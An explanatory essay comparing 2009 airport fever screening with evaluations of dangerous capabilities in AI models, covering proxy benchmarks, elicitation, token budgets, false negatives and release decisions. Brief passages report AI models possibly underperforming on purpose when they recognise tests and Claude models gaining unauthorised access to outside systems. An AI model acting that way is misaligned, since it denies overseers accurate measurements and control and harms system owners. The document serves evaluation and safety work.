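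Among general-purpose language models, general scores are almost certainly linked more strongly to scores on hazardous subjects than fever is to influenza, a link that was weak both in the volunteer experiments and at Christchurch airport. But none of these sources gives a correlation coefficient for general and hazardous scores, and two scores can rise together over the years without ranking this year's models in the same order. A screen has to distinguish between models close to the alarm threshold, where the correlation may be weaker.

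The comparison with influenza also makes the AI tests look better than they are, because a written test on a hazardous subject is itself only a proxy for danger. A correlation between two sets of test scores is closer to a correlation between forehead and ear temperatures, which can be high even if neither is a good indicator of infection. NTI (2026), an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, states that tests of models, of safeguards and of the help people get from AI do not directly measure biological risk.

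Vaccaro and colleagues propose a better comparison, in which researchers measure how much several models improve people's performance on realistic tasks and then check whether benchmark scores predict the improvement. A reliable formula for predicting it would let developers estimate a new model's danger from cheap tests and save human trials for the models with high estimates. So far, researchers have few good trials to base such a formula on.

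General scores may be useless for screening specialised models. Evo 2 reads and writes DNA, so it cannot answer written questions about mathematics or general knowledge, and a screen based on such questions would miss it even if it had dangerous capabilities.

General scores are also weak predictors of whether a model will do harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' rankings in a popular contest of general ability with how often they chose safe behaviour in simulated tasks, and found a correlation of only about 0.10. This matters because a capable model that refuses to help is less useful to a malicious user. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which a language model's refusals were a poor guide to how hazardous its protein designs were.

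### Knowledge tests that raise false alarms

Proxy screens can also flag models that give people little practical help. Many companies screen for biological danger with written questions, and by early 2025 the best models were beating human experts on most of them. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work.

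In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the three most common public biorisk tests. They consider the virology test the most informative because its questions require practical knowledge that is hard to find online. One part of LAB-Bench asks models to spot errors inserted into published procedures, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. The third, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, mostly tests textbook knowledge.

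Ho and Berg conclude that a low score is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous, because written questions leave out manual skill and access to a laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares several recent models on the chemistry questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, where guessing would score 25 per cent. The models scored between 58.6 and 78.2 per cent. Beam scored 62.4 per cent, which its developers describe as limited capability, but a middling score is hard to interpret because the test does not establish the score at which a model would be useful to an attacker.

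#### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that CSIS cites, which was run to test whether models with high scores help beginners do real laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to attempt five tasks without instruction from staff. The main three were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

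Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

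The result surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the others would finish. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it cannot rule out a moderate benefit. It does make a very large benefit unlikely, at least for novices using those models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold effect in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

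#### The same generation of models on written tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices with many of the same models, but on work they could do at a computer. Ten people without a science background answered questions from six tests over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer problems, usually one each. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

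| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Type of work | Practical laboratory tasks | Written and programming tasks |
| Time allowed | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Estimated effect of AI | Success 1.4 times as likely on a typical task | Answers 4.2 times as accurate |
| 95 per cent interval | 0.74 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

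The two effects were measured on different outcomes in different people, so their ratio has no exact meaning. Still, the contrast suggests that written tests overstate how much these models would have helped a beginner in a laboratory. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so part of the problem was that people did not make full use of the models. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

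#### Why the gap may be closing

A reanalysis of the trial's records casts doubt on the idea that a lack of hands-on skill protects the public even when models know a great deal. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the DNA assembly task, which begins with a choice of materials that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and that only 12 of them, or 21 per cent, had then succeeded. Laboratory notebooks showed that just 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the practical stage was 41 per cent.

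Many of the others had failed before their manual skill mattered, and the models' advice was often wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence.

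A high score on a biology test in mid-2025 may therefore have been a false alarm about novices but a useful early warning about the models that followed. The trial also did not measure the effect on trained biologists, who can recognise bad advice and already have the practical skills that the novices lacked. Another trial would be needed to find out whether a newer model changes the result. The first cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and the companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

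## Tests that understate what a model can do

At Narita, thermal cameras detected only about half of the fevers of 38°C or more. A test can similarly give a low score to an AI model that has a dangerous capability. The cause is often how testers ran the test. They may have allowed too little computing power, supplied poor tools or stopped too soon.

### How testers draw out a model's abilities

A model seldom does its best work when someone just types in a question. Elicitation is the effort to find out the most a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can prompt the model to break a problem into parts, let it run code or search the internet, ask for several answers and choose the best, or have several copies criticise each other's work.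 They can also place it in a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands on a computer, shows it the results and lets it continue until the task is finished.

METR (2024) sets out a procedure for making tests less likely to understate what a model can do. Testers first train the model to follow instructions and use tools. They then run it on a set of practice tasks, read its failures, and improve the prompts, tools or training. Once they have dealt with the main problems, they run it on a separate set of test tasks and sort the remaining failures.

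| Type of failure | Example | What testers do in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix the problem and run the task again, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Count it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it uses up its budget | Fix it, or count it as a failure if they already worked on such problems in practice |

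METR recommends counting some failures as successes to estimate what someone could get out of the model with moderate effort, without making testers do all of that work themselves. METR described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. In its *autonomy evals guide*, METR says it hopes a small, experienced team could manage this level of elicitation within a month.

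### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that breaks into a test computer can break into that kind of computer, but one that fails may either lack the ability or not have been given the right prompt or tool. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testers have no principled way to distinguish these cases, because they cannot know whether there is a better way to draw out the model's abilities. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and OpenAI accepts this about its own tests.

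A test score is not a completely firm lower bound on what a model can do. A model trained on a task's solution may repeat it without being able to solve similar problems, so METR advises testers to look for signs of this, such as long word-for-word passages from a published answer. Success on test tasks is also weak evidence of how the model would do against a well-defended network.

A lower bound may still be good enough for judging misuse, because testers only need to find what an attacker could get the model to do. Testers have some advantages over attackers, since they can work with versions that have had no safety training and can fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a determined government. If someone steals the model or its developer publishes the parameters, attackers gain much the same advantages.

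### Small computing budgets

Most tests limit how many tokens a model may use on each task, which keeps costs down and makes results easy to compare. Until late 2025 the limit made little difference, because models soon got stuck. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

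A later analysis suggests why. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person would need for a task with the fewest tokens any AI agent used to solve it. The data cover 78 cybersecurity tasks, which AISI gave to 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, and 211 software tasks from METR, which used 20 models, some of them much older. In both sets, longer tasks took more tokens. Doubling the human time multiplied the tokens by between about 1.6 and 2, although individual tasks varied widely. (AISI's round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week rise faster than that.)

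A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, including the most worrying ones. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it on a budget of under 30 million tokens.

AISI summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made the past year's progress look about 60 per cent faster.

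AISI had used the smaller budget on purpose. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that a constant limit lets researchers compare models over time, and that without one the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A constant limit is sensible for measuring a trend, but tests run under it are a poor basis for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

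#### The same model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a developer sets its alarm threshold at 20 per cent success on a set of difficult hacking tasks. AISI gives an illustrative example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, so it would reach the threshold only with the larger budget. That budget is 25 times the smaller one, or about 4.6 doublings. If each doubling raises the success rate by the same amount, the increase is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

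With a budget of 2 million tokens, the model scores far below the 20 per cent threshold and looks safe. At 10 million tokens it scores 17.5 per cent, still below the threshold. It reaches 20 per cent at about 14 million tokens and is well over at 50 million. The developer could give the model five times the original budget and still miss the capability.

Attackers could easily afford the larger budget, because a run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testers spend more because they repeat runs. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 78 tasks would cost about $3,900. That is little for a large developer, but harder tests with budgets in the hundreds of millions of tokens would cost far more.

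#### Where a larger budget helps

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger inference budgets than usual on five public tests. The table gives the average gain over the usual budget or, where the usual budget is a range, over the top of that range.

| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
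|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so it is very rough. The software tests gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large, whereas on HealthBench every model stopped improving within a small budget. On HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92 per cent of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept repeating similar answers, and the rest because it had used up its tokens. Extra tokens would have done little for most of those runs without some other change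 to the test.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger token budgets improved models' results on a test of hacking skills, but not meaningfully on a test of investigating attacks. On the investigation test, models often used the extra tokens for more searches after they had already missed the key piece of evidence.

Larger budgets seem to help most when a model can check its own work. In hacking, a model can test whether its program gets into the system and try again if it doesn't. A person growing a virus may wait days for a result and still not know what went wrong. None of these experiments tested biological weapons skills, so the large gains in hacking may not carry over to those skills.

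The scoring may also overstate what the models can do. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of a model's answers was correct, even if the model later gave a different one. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model answer repeatedly raised its success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the researchers told it whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they did not. The higher figure is a fair estimate of the gain for an attacker who can test each attempt, but it is too high for one who cannot.

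### Refusals and thin tools

A model that refuses to answer a question about a dangerous virus may still know the answer. METR counts refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. For this reason, developers often give testers a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. Testers who have only the public product may also face limits on how many questions they can ask and filters that block questions or answers.

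According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that choose to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give outside testers adequate access, including to the model versions with the fewest safety measures. A model's refusals may still protect the public from casual users, but testers should measure that protection separately from what the model knows. Otherwise, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that a thin layer of training hides it.

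Poor tools can make a test understate a model's ability even more. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, exploited only 5 per cent of a certain type of software flaw. A team at the Naptime project then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

Better tools can raise a model's score more than a higher token limit does. *AgentXploit* (2026) compares Codex, a general coding agent, with a system built to find security flaws in AI agents. Codex succeeded on 38.4 per cent of the tasks with its usual token limit and on 45.8 per cent with four times as many tokens. When both systems had the same limit per task, Codex reached 46.3 per cent and the specialised system reached 59.3 per cent. A tester who had only raised Codex's limit would have seen its score level off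 and might have mistaken that for the limit of what AI could do.

The EU code also covers tools and budgets. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art and match what likely attackers could do.

A model may also underperform deliberately if it can tell it is being tested. The closest parallel at the airport is fever-reducing medicine, which five of the nine infected travellers at Narita had taken. Travellers mostly took such medicine for comfort, though, and not to deceive anyone.

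### Days where testers once had weeks

Good elicitation takes time, and outside testers are getting less of it. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had only days with a new model, down from weeks. They often shared a single connection to it with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Developers give access voluntarily, so testers have little power to demand more.

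*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI and the testing company Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. SecureBio had somewhat longer with GPT-6.2 Astra, about 15 working days. The EU code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, according to the paper, testers can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests, build better scaffolds or repeat runs that went wrong.

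Short deadlines also affect which tests people build. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's hacking tests, a staff member explains that AISI chose automated tests early on partly because it often had little time with a model before release. As a result, the expert-led follow-up can resemble the quick screen it is supposed to check.

Longer testing also takes up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release. The developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so a thorough 20-day evaluation could describe a version that nobody will ever use.

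### A formal model of missed capabilities

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically how imperfect tests affect estimates of danger. It assumes that danger runs along a single scale and that each test checks for a particular level. An AI system always fails tests above its true level, but it may also fail tests below it. Its estimated danger is the level of the hardest test it passes.

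Under these assumptions the estimate can never be too high, and it is too low whenever the system fails the tests closest to its true level. (Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but their formula subtracts the true level from the average estimate, which gives a negative number.)

Let *y* be the true level and *r*(*u*) the rate at which tests detect danger at level *u*. The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level *x* is

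P(estimate ≤ *x*) = exp(−∫ₓʸ *r*(*u*) d*u*).

The integral adds up the detection rates between *x* and *y*. The more good tests there are in that range, the less likely the system is to fail them all. If the rate is a constant *k*, the chance of failing them all is *e* to the power −*k*(*y* − *x*), and the average shortfall approaches 1/*k* as systems become more dangerous.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is 5 and a system's true level is 7. With a detection rate of 0.5, the average estimate is about 5.1, and the system has a 37 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold. Raising the rate to 2 increases the average estimate to 6.5 and reduces the chance of a miss to under 2 per cent.

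Bova and colleagues also consider testing that becomes sparse at the top of the scale. With a constant detection rate, their weaker set of tests has just under a 10 per cent chance of failing to detect that systems have crossed the threshold by the time they reach level 10. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, that chance rises to 40 per cent. With the same drop, their stronger set, which has four times the detection rate up to level 6, misses the crossing about 10 per cent of the time.

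Small token budgets probably produce this second pattern, because they cut off work on hard tasks and leave easy ones almost unaffected. The true chance of a miss could also be higher than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that failures on different tests are independent, whereas a refusal or a faulty scaffold can make a model fail many tests at once.

The downward bias follows from the assumptions made by Bova and colleagues, who did not measure it in real tests. They accept that these assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and could not work out detection rates from published evaluations. Real tests also produce false positives. Because the estimate depends on the hardest test passed, one lucky guess or memorised answer could push it too high.

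### Gains that arrive after the test

Many infected travellers landed before their fever began, so even a perfect thermometer would have missed them. A model can also pass an accurate test and become more capable later. According to UK AISI, a model may need new tests after release if, for example, it is given web search, connected to other software, fine-tuned for a particular field, or made able to handle longer documents.

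A test can also understate what a model can do if the model is trained further afterwards. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer version of the same model. The newer version completed the 20-hour company network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A safety decision based only on tests of the first version would have been out of date, although the model's name had not changed.

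Users can make some of these changes themselves when a developer publishes a model's parameters. Fine-tuning could undo the filtering of Evo 2's training data, and UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reported in October 2026 that it may also undo filtering in open protein models. Price cuts also matter, because in a few years a criminal may be able to afford what only a government can afford today.

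Influenza's incubation period is easier to plan for than later gains in a model's abilities, because it is short and well known. Japan's health centres could stop telephoning travellers after a week or so, but a model may gain nothing for a year and then improve sharply when someone writes a better scaffold. However, an infection develops without anyone's help, while a developer that keeps its model on its own computers decides when to add tools or training and can retest the model before doing so.

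Like Google, METR recommends a safety margin to cover what the model might do with more elicitation or time. It also recommends checking the margin afterwards by asking another team to improve on the result and by comparing the forecast with what the model later does.

### Whether repeated testing solves the problem

Airport screeners had a few seconds with each passenger, whereas AI testers can copy a model, run it thousands of times and choose the conditions. It may seem, then, that they could repeat a test until they are sure.

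Repeating a test reduces the chance that a model fails through bad luck. If a model succeeds at a task 5 per cent of the time, it has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. But if the task takes 30 million tokens, 20 attempts of 2 million tokens each are all too short to complete it. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short attempts raised the success rate from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent. On FrontierMath, they raised it only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

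At Christchurch, the second temperature check would have cleared every infected traveller the camera had flagged. Repeating a test of a model under the same conditions has the same weakness. Testers gain much more by changing the conditions. They can remove refusals, improve the tools and raise the budget until the score stops rising. Airports lacked this advantage, because examining a traveller for longer could not make a fever appear.

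It is still hard to know how large a token budget a test needs. UK AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on its simulated networks by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. It is trying to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones, and to find the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks. Even if it finds that budget, the *AgentXploit* comparison shows that a score can level off with one set of tools and rise again with another.

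Retesting also depends on access. Outside testers with a few days and a shared connection cannot try many conditions, even if the model can in principle be run any number of times. They have more time to test after release, but by then other people are using the model, and if the developer has published the parameters, nobody can recall the copies.

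## What a negative result proves and who gets a second test

Passengers who did not set off an alarm in 2009 entered the country, and a developer whose automated tests find nothing worrying can usually release the model. How reassuring a negative result is depends on how many cases the screen misses and how common the infection or dangerous capability is among those screened.

### Bayes' rule for a negative result

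Bayes' rule gives the chance that a case has the target even though the screen did not flag it. If *p* is the chance before the test, then

chance after a negative result = *p*(1 − sensitivity) / [*p*(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity].

The numerator is the share of all cases that have the target but go unflagged, and the denominator is the share of all cases that go unflagged, with or without the target.

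At Sydney, 45 of 625,147 passengers were known to be infected, so *p* was about 0.0072 per cent. With the airport's sensitivity of 6.67 per cent and specificity of 99.1 per cent, the chance that a cleared passenger was infected was about 0.0068 per cent, so 99.993 per cent of cleared passengers were healthy. An airport that cleared everyone without screening would also have been right 99.993 per cent of the time. Nearly every cleared passenger was healthy because infection was rare, and screening contributed almost nothing to that result.

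Gunaratnam and colleagues did not publish a figure of this kind. They thought it could not be calculated reliably because some cleared passengers may have fallen ill later without seeing a doctor. If doctors diagnosed only a quarter of the infected travellers the airport missed, the chance of infection was about 0.0274 per cent before screening and 0.0271 per cent after it. Undiagnosed cases would therefore mean that the risk was higher and the screen even less informative.

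A negative result multiplies the odds that a case has the target by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. If this ratio were 1, the result would carry no information. At Sydney it was 0.94, so a negative result cut the odds of infection by about 6 per cent.

#### The same rule for an AI model

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer believes its new model has a 30 per cent chance of having some dangerous capability. For a single new model, this base rate is a judgement based on what earlier models could do and how fast they have been improving, whereas at an airport it is the proportion of arriving passengers who are infected.

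Out of 1,000 models like this one, 300 would have the capability. A screen as accurate as Sydney's would flag 20 of those 300 and miss 280. It would leave about 974 models unflagged, and 29 per cent of them would have the capability. A screen with 90 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity would miss only 30 of the 300. It would leave 520 models unflagged, and about 6 per cent of them would have the capability.

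| Chance before the test | After a negative result at Sydney's accuracy | After a negative result with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0072% | 0.0068% | 0.0010% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 29% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 49% | 12.5% |

Two people who trust the same screen can therefore disagree about whether a model is safe because they started from different estimates of the danger. A negative result would lower an estimate of 10 per cent to below 2 per cent, but would lower an estimate of 50 per cent only to one in eight.

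Even the better screen may not be good enough. To bring a 30 per cent chance down to 1 per cent with a specificity of 70 per cent, a screen would need a sensitivity of more than 98 per cent. A second negative result, from an independent test as good as the better screen, would lower the chance to about 0.9 per cent. But tests of AI models are rarely independent, since a refusal or poor tools can make both tests miss a capability.

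A positive result can be informative even if a negative result from the same screen is not. At a base rate of 30 per cent, a positive from a screen with Sydney's accuracy would raise the chance that a system is dangerous to about 75 per cent, because the screen gives so few false alarms. A positive from the more sensitive screen would raise it only to 56 per cent. In many capability tests, too, a success is probably much stronger evidence than a failure.

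### Missed cases that nobody counts

Developers can use the formula only if they know their screen's sensitivity, and they cannot learn it from flagged cases alone. Follow-up tests on flagged cases separate true positives from false alarms, but if unflagged cases get no follow-up test, the false negatives are never counted. This is the verification gap, and medical statisticians call the resulting error verification bias.

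At Christchurch, Priest and colleagues also swabbed travellers whom the screening had not flagged, so they could count the infections it missed. They knew of no earlier airport study that had tested such travellers for either fever or influenza.

Their data show how misleading the results would have been if nurses had swabbed only the travellers who screened positive. If they had swabbed only those whose camera reading reached 35.4°C, they would have found 26 infections and known nothing of the other four, so the camera would have seemed to catch every case when it actually caught 87 per cent. If they had swabbed only the seven travellers with a temperature of 37.8°C or above, they would have found no influenza and might have concluded that none was arriving. In fact, 20 of the 1,057 travellers in the random sample were infected. At that rate, about 100 of the 5,274 people who returned a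 questionnaire had influenza.

The gap also distorts later decisions about the alarm threshold. Each false alarm takes staff time and leaves a record, whereas a miss has no visible effect. People who adjust a screen using only its flagged cases will therefore tend to raise the threshold. Google, for example, may adjust an alert threshold after closer study of a flagged model, but it cannot learn that the threshold should be lower from a model that falls below it and gets no closer study.

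Doctors later diagnosed some of the travellers whom the airports had missed, but a capability that an AI screen misses may be discovered only when someone is caught using it or another researcher happens to test for it. However, a developer can keep a copy of an old model and retest it years later, long after a traveller would have recovered from influenza.

#### A search that missed an incident

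Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic reported three incidents in July. The search had left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omitted transcripts in August, only because they were collecting material to share with METR.

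Anthropic then searched much more widely, in two stages. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million (about 2 per cent) to Claude for closer review. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four known incidents again is a useful but weak check on the search. A search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about once in 16 tries. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are little evidence of whether the search would find a different kind of incident. The other 472 million transcripts never reached the second stage. That matters less than it would at an airport, since people often have influenza without a fever, while a model can hardly break into an outside system without some connection to it.

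### Second tests for cleared models

To measure how many dangerous models a screen misses, a developer would have to give expert-led tests to some of the models it has cleared. OpenAI's rules allow such a test, called a Deep Dive, but do not require it. METR's template for smaller companies requires nothing more once the scores are low. Developers may still test cleared models privately, even though these policies don't require it.

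Occasional Deep Dives would not be enough to measure sensitivity. If OpenAI orders them only when something else about a model causes concern, the models it examines will not be representative of those below the threshold. The Christchurch researchers avoided this problem by choosing half of all travellers at random.

Outside reviewers come closest to providing a second test, but they depend heavily on the developer. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, it relied mainly on scores Anthropic reported for 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of its staff. METR also ran a small number of its own tests during 10 business days of access. A review like this can reveal that a developer has drawn the wrong conclusion from its scores, but is less likely to reveal that the scores themselves are too low.

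Outsiders also concentrate on the most capable models, which developers already watch most closely. Specialised biological models rarely get even a first assessment, so a dangerous one could go undetected for a long time.

#### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In its autumn 2026 reviews, METR considered the broader question of whether Anthropic's evidence justified its conclusions about risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

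They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, and they judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. Some examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger "covert capabilities", and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

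Misalignment is a different target from dangerous capability, but Bayes' rule applies to both. If a company's methods would give a reassuring answer whether the risk was high or low, the answer should not change anyone's estimate. People are left with their earlier estimate, which in this case rested on the models' limited abilities. Similarly, Sydney's cleared passengers were safe because influenza was still uncommon among travellers. It later became more common, and AI models are becoming more capable, so this kind of reassurance does not last.

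For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research and draws on extensive unpublished data. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If nobody recognises a crossing until a review in November, the company loses some of its time to prepare.

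### Two decision rules

Airports in 2009 cleared every traveller unless something flagged them. The alternative is to treat every case as dangerous unless someone can rule that out. A country that applied this rule to influenza would have to quarantine every arrival until a reliable test came back negative.

The choice between the rules depends on how likely an unflagged case is to be dangerous and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Restricting unflagged cases is worthwhile if missing one dangerous case does more harm than restricting all the harmless cases alongside it. For every infected passenger who got through at Sydney, about 14,700 apparently healthy ones did too. Quarantining them all would have made sense only if one missed infection did more harm than 14,700 unnecessary quarantines, which is hard to believe when the virus was also arriving by other routes.

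The balance is very different for the imagined AI models. The better screen leaves 490 harmless and 30 dangerous models unflagged, a ratio of about 16 to one. With a screen as accurate as Sydney's, the ratio is about two and a half to one. If missing a serious weapons capability would do more harm than 16 unnecessary delays, the developer should restrict even the models that passed the better screen. This assumes that the restrictions would prevent the harm, and it depends on the starting estimate that 30 per cent of the models are dangerous.

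The second rule is also more practical for AI. No country could have isolated everyone who landed, but the leading developers release few enough frontier models to study each one closely.

The main difficulty is finding tests that can rule danger out. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions, and partly on the general trend and information from Anthropic. That judgement may be sound, but no test result ruled the capability out.

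A developer that applied the second rule strictly could end up restricting every new model until someone built harder tests, while one that applied it loosely could decide that almost any evidence was enough. The rule needs to define "rule out" with a number or a named standard, because otherwise the result depends on who is judging.

Developers can also prepare for danger before they have test results for a new model. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's models improved on practice hacking exercises, known as capture-the-flag challenges, from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity. In effect, it used the trend to raise its estimate of the danger before testing each model.

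### OpenAI's Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI applied the second rule to Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its framework. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert opinion. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

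OpenAI (2026) concluded from the Hugging Face incident in July that abilities seen in tests also work against real systems, so the company may have rated an earlier model, Sol, too low. But Sol acted together with a stronger unreleased prototype, so the incident does not show that Sol alone met the definition of Critical.

Before it had proof, OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended automatic monitoring to everything the model did as an agent, including during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required.

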